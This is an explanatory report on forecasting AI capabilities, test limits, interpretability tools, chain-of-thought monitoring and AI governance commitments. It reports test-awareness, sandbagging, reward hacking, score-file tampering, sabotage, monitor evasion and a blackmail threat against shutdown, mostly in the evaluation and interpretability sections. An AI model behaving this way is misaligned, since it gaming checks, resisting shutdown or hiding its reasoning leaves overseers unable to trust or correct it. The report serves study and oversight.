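Some newer methods look better. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for how much text a model can use as well as its training. Its predictions held up on models whose training compute varied a thousandfold. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the accuracy of other models. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it worked on families of models it had not seen. Lourie and Cho, who had helped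 document the problem, also worked on this paper.

These methods can forecast only abilities that somebody has a test for. An average error of 2% can also include a large error on an important task. Hu and colleagues used published models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a company's largest private model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities as long as the mix of training data stays the same. A developer may change that mix from one model to the next, which is one reason to be cautious about these forecasts.

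### Forecasts that results have overtaken

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation scores each completed level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 1% on that level.

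People can solve all of the games. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

Squaring makes inefficient play look worse, but it does not explain the size of this change. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves as a typical person, so any level it finished would have earned about 4% or more. The best model in March scored 0.5%, so it was finishing very little.

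Before the launch, the foundation had also predicted that AI would keep needing more moves than people even when it could solve the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one of its setups, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The foundation does not regard this as proof of human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

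AISI had to revise its estimates for cyberattacks as well. It measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over two years, the earlier estimate implies tasks 8 times as long and the later one about 34 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI says its curve describes the past and is not a forecast, but anyone who had used it for planning would have underestimated these two models.

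Experts have done no better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey about FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 the news site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Although the two sets of problems differ, this score on the harder set makes the forecast look much too low.

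People have also overestimated AI. In one study the Report cites, software developers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks. A high test score does not always mean a model is useful at work.

### What an existing model can do

A developer can misjudge a model that it has already built, because test results depend on the software around the model, the instructions and the computing power it may use. Astra scored 62.7% at the ARC games in the standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. TNW points out that with those tools and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum reasoning.

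The software built around a model can greatly change its score on a single task. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that outside researchers had built. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. Someone who tested only the plain model would have wrongly reported that it could not play the first game.

AISI limits each attempt in its main set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and performance would probably still improve beyond that. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI's earlier results for Mythos Preview were therefore out of date even though no new model had been released.

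Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a better method might succeed where others failed. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on developers being willing to assume that a model is dangerous when tests are inconclusive.

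### Why tests mislead

Some tests are now too easy to measure the newest models. The longest task in AISI's main cyber set would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. This result cannot show whether a model would fail at a 20-hour task or could work for a week. METR, whose tasks mostly concern software, said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could estimate Mythos Preview's level only as "at least 16 hours".

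Longer tests are expensive because someone has to find out how long the tasks take people. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

Tests can also contain mistakes. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Another fault is contamination, where a model has seen the test, or something very like it, during training. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched the right colours to the numbers although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The model had evidently seen puzzles of this type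 before, though this doesn't prove that it had memorised any answers.

A harder problem is that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking this kind of exploit. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

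Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks, but it recognises when it is being tested nine times out of ten and never takes the action in those cases. On average, 1,000 tests would produce one forbidden action instead of ten, and the developer would conclude that the model was ten times safer than it is. Running 100,000 tests would make the developer more confident of the wrong figure. More realistic tests would help, but the developer would still need a way to tell whether the model had recognised them as tests.

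A good test result is weaker evidence when the developer cannot rule out that the model behaved well only because it was being tested. Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently, however, and underperformance in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Even a fair test covers only some of the settings in which people will use a model. The Report mentions that people have got round safeguards just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. During a long task, an agent that runs out of room for its records may summarise them, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that the summary may leave out a safety instruction that has not yet been relevant. The agent could then break a rule it had followed in every short test.

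Training a model for one purpose can also change behaviour that seems unrelated. In one study described in the Report, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on others, an effect called "emergent misalignment". In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't tell the user about the flaws. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no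 such answers.

When the requests in the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a computer security class, the model did not become hostile, so the code alone was not responsible for the hostility. One plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who harms people on purpose, and it then acted that way elsewhere.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports the effect with other kinds of harmful training data, such as bad medical advice, and in models with only half a billion parameters. It also mentions that experts surveyed before the original finding was published had considered such a result very unlikely.

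These experiments used deliberately harmful examples, which a careful developer would try to remove. Anthropic researchers came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks Anthropic actually used. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented these wider effects. Developers can therefore counter some surprises of this kind, but only after they have been discovered.

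### What this does to thresholds

Many rules for AI apply only above a threshold, so someone has to predict or measure how dangerous a model is. The simplest threshold is the amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's 2025 safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26.

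Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and that amount does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. But the relation between computing power and danger keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today would need only 10^25 if it were trained 1.3 to 3.3 years from now. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover the later model, although it could do everything the earlier one could.

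Training after the initial stage further weakens the relation between training compute and capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ greatly because of what developers do afterwards. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which does not add to its training compute.

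Regulators can still use computing power as a first filter to decide which models to examine. The EU's law partly addresses the weaknesses of this filter by letting the European Commission also designate models that fall below the threshold.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. These thresholds relate more directly to the danger, but they depend on the tests described above. A developer also needs to act before a model reaches the threshold, because safeguards take time to build.

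Suppose a developer needs a new safeguard by the time models can complete cyberattacks that take an expert eight hours, and the safeguard takes six months to build. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every eight months, the developer should start building when models can complete attacks of about 4.8 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the developer should start at about 3.3 hours. A developer that relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months would have started too late, even if it had followed its own framework exactly.

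### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A published model is an extreme case, because nobody can recall it once its dangers become known.

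The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its own version the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may set rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. AI makes the dilemma worse because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. CeSIA concludes that governments need to find points where they can influence development before new capabilities appear or spread.

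One reply is that the trends have been steady enough to plan by. When AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months. METR's results on a different set of tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI also says the direction of change and the rapid growth were consistent across the models, methods and independent data it examined.

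This reply is largely right about the general pace of progress. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law doesn't have to know whether models will by then handle tasks 8 times or 34 times as long as they can now. In either case, it has good reason not to write the law around today's models.

But trends can end, as when passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. According to the Report, AI progress could plausibly either halt or accelerate sharply by 2030, and experts largely disagree about which is more likely.

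The trends also measure only how long a task a model can complete. They don't show which dangerous abilities will come with that improvement, or whether the model will use its abilities as its developer intended. For example, Betley and colleagues could not have predicted from task lengths that training a model to write insecure code would make it hostile to people.

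## How much can developers explain of what happens inside a model?

Developers might be surprised less often if they understood how their models work inside. They can look up every number in a model, but they can explain only a small part of what the numbers do together. Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to explain more. Their methods have helped expose misbehaviour before a model's release, but none comes close to explaining everything a model does.

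### Why a trained model is opaque

A programmer can often explain what ordinary software did by pointing to the lines of code responsible, because someone wrote them for a purpose. But a language model develops its problem-solving methods during training, as billions of weights change. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of what they do. In Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares building a model to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed a plant without knowing how it works.

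A model processes text in a series of layers, which contain many small units called neurons. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label each one with a single concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mixed responses partly to "superposition", in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them.

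Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. "Texas" activates neuron A, "poetry" activates neuron B, and "anger" activates both. A researcher can't tell Texas from anger by looking only at A, but can by looking at both neurons. The scheme fails for a poem about Texas, which activates the same neurons as anger. If such poems are rare, the model can represent the third concept with few errors. Large models seem to share neurons among concepts in this way on a vast scale.

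### Splitting activity into features

To separate the concepts, researchers can train another network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the model's activity at one point, which is a list of numbers, and converts it into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features alone. In a simple version, training makes this total as small as possible:

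(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (sum of the features' values)

The error term rewards accuracy, while the other term, weighted by λ, penalises using many features. When both neurons in the two-neuron model are active, an autoencoder could explain this with one feature (anger) or two (Texas and poetry). The penalty favours anger, which is usually right but wrong for the poem about Texas.

Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. The names can be wrong even in simple cases. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features from a closely related method to study how a model adds. They first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could test every sum, but nobody can test every sentence that might activate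 a feature named "harmful request".

Features can also be narrower than researchers would like. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve.

### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder shows which concepts are active at one point, but not how the model uses them. To trace this, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the model's answer. They make one as follows:

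1. They train features to reproduce what the neurons in each layer do with their input, then substitute the features for the neurons. The resulting "replacement model" for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run a single prompt and add corrections, called error nodes, wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. They calculate each feature's influence on later features by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
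4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of items in the graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

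The graph contained features for Dallas, for Texas and for capitals, as well as features that make the model more likely to say "Austin". The researchers sorted these into groups by hand. The Dallas group activated the Texas group, which combined with the capital group to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

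This was only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and Claude named other states' capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

That is strong evidence for the Texas step, because a model relying only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". But it explains only one word that a small model wrote in response to a nine-word prompt.

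### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, features accounted for 61% of the influence on the output by a strict measure. The other 39% passed through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A looser measure that counts partial explanations put the explained share at 80%. In another test, the researchers replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer model with features and made no corrections for error. On prompts that excluded the easiest words, this version chose the same next word as the original half the time.

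The graphs also do not explain a model's "attention", which determines the earlier words it draws on at each point. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered B because B was the correct option, but not how it had identified B as correct.

Failures on unusual prompts matter more for safety. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude had refused a disguised request for malicious software, almost everything on the disguised words was an error node, which represents computation the method can't explain. An auditor would particularly want to understand cases like this, but the method is worst at them because they look least like the text the researchers used to train the features.

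The work is also slow. Someone with training can usually understand a graph in one to two hours if the method works, and checking the result takes longer. Anthropic estimates that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours, while an agent's record of a single task can run to many thousands of words. At two hours each, 10,000 short prompts would take an auditor 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and only about 2,500 of the graphs would be satisfying.

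Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computations. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and uses a method that would find such a goal 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%, whereas a method that would find the goal 95% of the time would lower it to about 0.6%. The auditor can therefore conclude little from a clean result without knowing how often the method misses such goals.

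### A change of course at Google DeepMind

These difficulties have led some researchers to lower their aims. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models and helped found the field. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

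In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now prefers problems where it can measure whether a method helps. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

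One such method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a chosen concept in a model's internal activity. For example, they might train it on activity from 1,000 honest and 1,000 dishonest answers, then use it to check new answers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes were "really boring" but worked. They need little enough computing power to run all the time. However, a probe can detect only the concept its makers chose, and it may pick up information that the model contains but does not use.

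Ameisen and colleagues cite work showing that sparse autoencoders performed poorly in some practical tests of classifying text and steering a model's behaviour. These results weaken the case for building safety checks on the features that autoencoders find, though they don't show that the features are meaningless.

### Reading a model's unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The tool lists words that a model is internally disposed to output, whether or not it outputs them.

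To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in activity at one layer would affect the words the model produces at that point or later. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's role in any one text. Applying the lens to a new prompt takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

For example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", although neither the question nor the answer contained that word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the "spider" pattern had helped produce the original answer.

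Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for auditors because deliberate planning probably needs several steps. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful habit automatic, allowing it to bypass these patterns. The lens also works poorly for concepts without a single-word name, gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the layers, and sometimes produces words in later layers that nobody can interpret.

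Anthropic has applied the lens to an example from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Auditors had asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it instead edited the file containing the score. As the model wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". Anthropic interprets this as a sign of the model's intentions, which may be right, but programmers also use "data manipulation" as a neutral term. Anyone who read the model's actions could also have seen, without the lens, that it had changed the file.

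The researchers also tested a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which did not appear for an unmodified model. The test is useful, but the researchers knew there was a hidden goal to find, so it can't show how often the lens would reveal an unexpected one.

Nanda reproduced the core results on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection Anthropic invited. His support carries some weight because he works for a competitor and used a model Anthropic did not make. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

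Nanda wants to use the lens on Google's Gemini models, mainly to suggest explanations that auditors can test. He expects many false positives and doesn't expect it to flag everything important, which he says "basically no existing interpretability technique" does.

### The chain of thought

Developers can get evidence with much less effort from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. Anyone with access can read it without special tools, and another AI model can check far more of it than people could. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning while investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

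This text is probably informative, because a standard model runs a fixed number of layers for each word it writes, which limits how much it can work out without writing anything down. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division.

But a model may not need to write down everything that affects its answer, and what it does write may be wrong. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude wrote that it had carried the 1, the method taught in schools. Its internal activity showed that one set of features had instead estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

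In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

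These results show that auditors can't infer that something had no influence on a model just because its reasoning doesn't mention it. The rates don't mean that a monitor would miss 61% to 75% of dangerous plans, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, whereas a complicated plan may require written steps.

### GPT-6 Astra becomes harder to monitor

The chain of thought may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra began its release in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card, a longer safety report, calls the change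 a "substantial decrease".

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results don't show whether Astra tends to do this without such instructions. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) therefore suggests that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. However, a fall in flags is harder to interpret if monitoring has become less effective. In a hypothetical case where a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive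 half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. Monitors can also look at a model's actions, so Astra may well be better behaved, but the number of flags alone can't establish this.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on LessWrong, claims that OpenAI uses no other technique to look inside its models and has no promising backup plan. OpenAI agrees that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

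Competition could make models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next word, so it can do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would probably work only if all the leading developers adopted it.

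### Could a rule require an explanation?

Suppose a law allowed a developer to release a model only if it could explain how the model decides whether to help with a dangerous request. The explanation would have to meet four conditions:

- It would have to be complete enough that no important cause was missing.
- It would have to be faithful, meaning that it described the process that really produced the behaviour.
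- An outsider would have to be able to repeat the analysis and get the same result.
- The work would have to be quick enough to finish before the release decision.

| Method | Complete? | Faithful? | Repeatable by an outsider? | Quick enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | No, satisfying for about a quarter of prompts | Partly, and experiments can confirm the main steps | Only with access to the model's internals | Only for a small number of short prompts |
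| J-lens | No, misses automatic processes and some concepts | Partly, but false positives are likely | Only with access to the model's internals | Yes, though interpreting the words takes judgement |
| Probes | No, each detects one chosen concept | Uncertain, since the model may not use what a probe detects | Only with access to the model's internals | Yes, once trained |
| Chain of thought | No, often omits influences such as hints | Sometimes | Yes, if the developer supplies the full text | Yes |

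None of these methods meets all four conditions. Combining them would help, because a probe might catch something that a model's written reasoning omits. But all of them could miss the same unfamiliar behaviour, and nobody knows how often this happens in real models.

Lack of access is the easiest obstacle to remove. Since Anthropic released the software described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can trace circuits in some open-weight models. To examine a private model, an outsider needs the developer's permission or a legal right. Even with access, two analysts might group or name the same features differently, so a regulator would have to specify which experiments could settle a disagreement.

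A strict version of the rule would therefore ban every frontier model. A lenient version could be worse than no rule, because a developer could satisfy it with a plausible explanation of how the model handles a few well-chosen prompts.

### The comparison with medicines and employees

Society relies on many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors have prescribed aspirin since 1899, but researchers only discovered how it relieves pain in the 1970s. Regulators can approve a medicine if trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, even if nobody knows how it works. Requiring a complete explanation first would have kept useful medicines from patients.

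Employers don't understand their employees' brains either. A bank decides whether to trust a cashier by checking her references, limiting how much money she handles and auditing the till. Asking her to explain herself has limits too, because people often invent explanations for their own choices, according to Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who contributed to the outside commentary on the J-lens. This makes Claude's mistaken account of its arithmetic less strange.

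This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation of every model, but the trials and track records that replace explanation are weaker evidence for AI. An approved medicine keeps the same active ingredient, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, and much of the evidence about the old one then no longer applies. A cashier builds up a record over years and can steal from only one till at a time, while copies of a model can make the same mistake in thousands of places at once.

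Some models, unlike medicines, can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic found evidence of this in a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Claude never did, but the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers repeated the test with patterns of this kind switched off, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail.

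A regulator that relied on trials could therefore ask developers to use interpretability to check whether a model detected a safety test and whether its behaviour depended on this. That is much easier than explaining the whole model, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that developers can sometimes do it. Regulators would still need to interpret the results carefully, because switching off patterns inside a model may disturb more than its detection of the test. They also couldn't infer from the altered Claude's threats how often the normal version would make them in a real office.

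## Which governance measures address which obstacle?

A regulator can demand a check like that only if a law gives it the power. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no such law for frontier models, so the US government relied on developers' promises. The European Union and some American states had gone further.

### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

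- monitoring of its models during training and use, partly to keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord mainly helps bystanders, because a company that kept the promise about hacking would prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It may also ease competition a little if the game between companies is a stag hunt, because six companies made the same promise on the same day.

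But breaking the promise carries no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method either, so a company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

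The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the government and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can't easily judge how good the auditor is.

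The Accord doesn't cover which uses are acceptable, and it doesn't bind developers that never signed it. The signatories treated it as provisional, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

### How much embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer admit a team of these evaluators to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. This could help with competition by letting developers confirm that their rivals have slowed down. It could also help with prediction, since evaluators would see how a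 model behaved during training as well as its final test results.

Anthropic has come close to what Amodei proposed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

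Redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did in METR's November report on Anthropic's speed, which came from a separate project. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR on those details, which is at least better than trusting the company selling the models.

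Altman promised "employee-like access" too, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is much narrower. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each of the four assessors will do:

- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
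- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All four projects seem useful. But, as Zvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

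The assessors' access to staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

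OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". The published terms support his criticism, though he may hold a grudge against the company.

Developers have some reason to limit access, because each outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

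Even full access may not be enough for a small team. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that banks get whole teams of examiners, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

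A rough calculation supports Krell. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, a total of 18 working days. Investigating each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California as thoroughly would take 1,440 working days, or about a year's work for six people. Most of the 80 were probably simpler, but those six people would also have many other things to check. The July investigators saved time by having AI agents read the records. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

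### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator, the European Commission, the strongest powers. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

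A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If skipping a required precaution would earn the company €100 million, skipping it becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of paying the full fine exceeds one in six.

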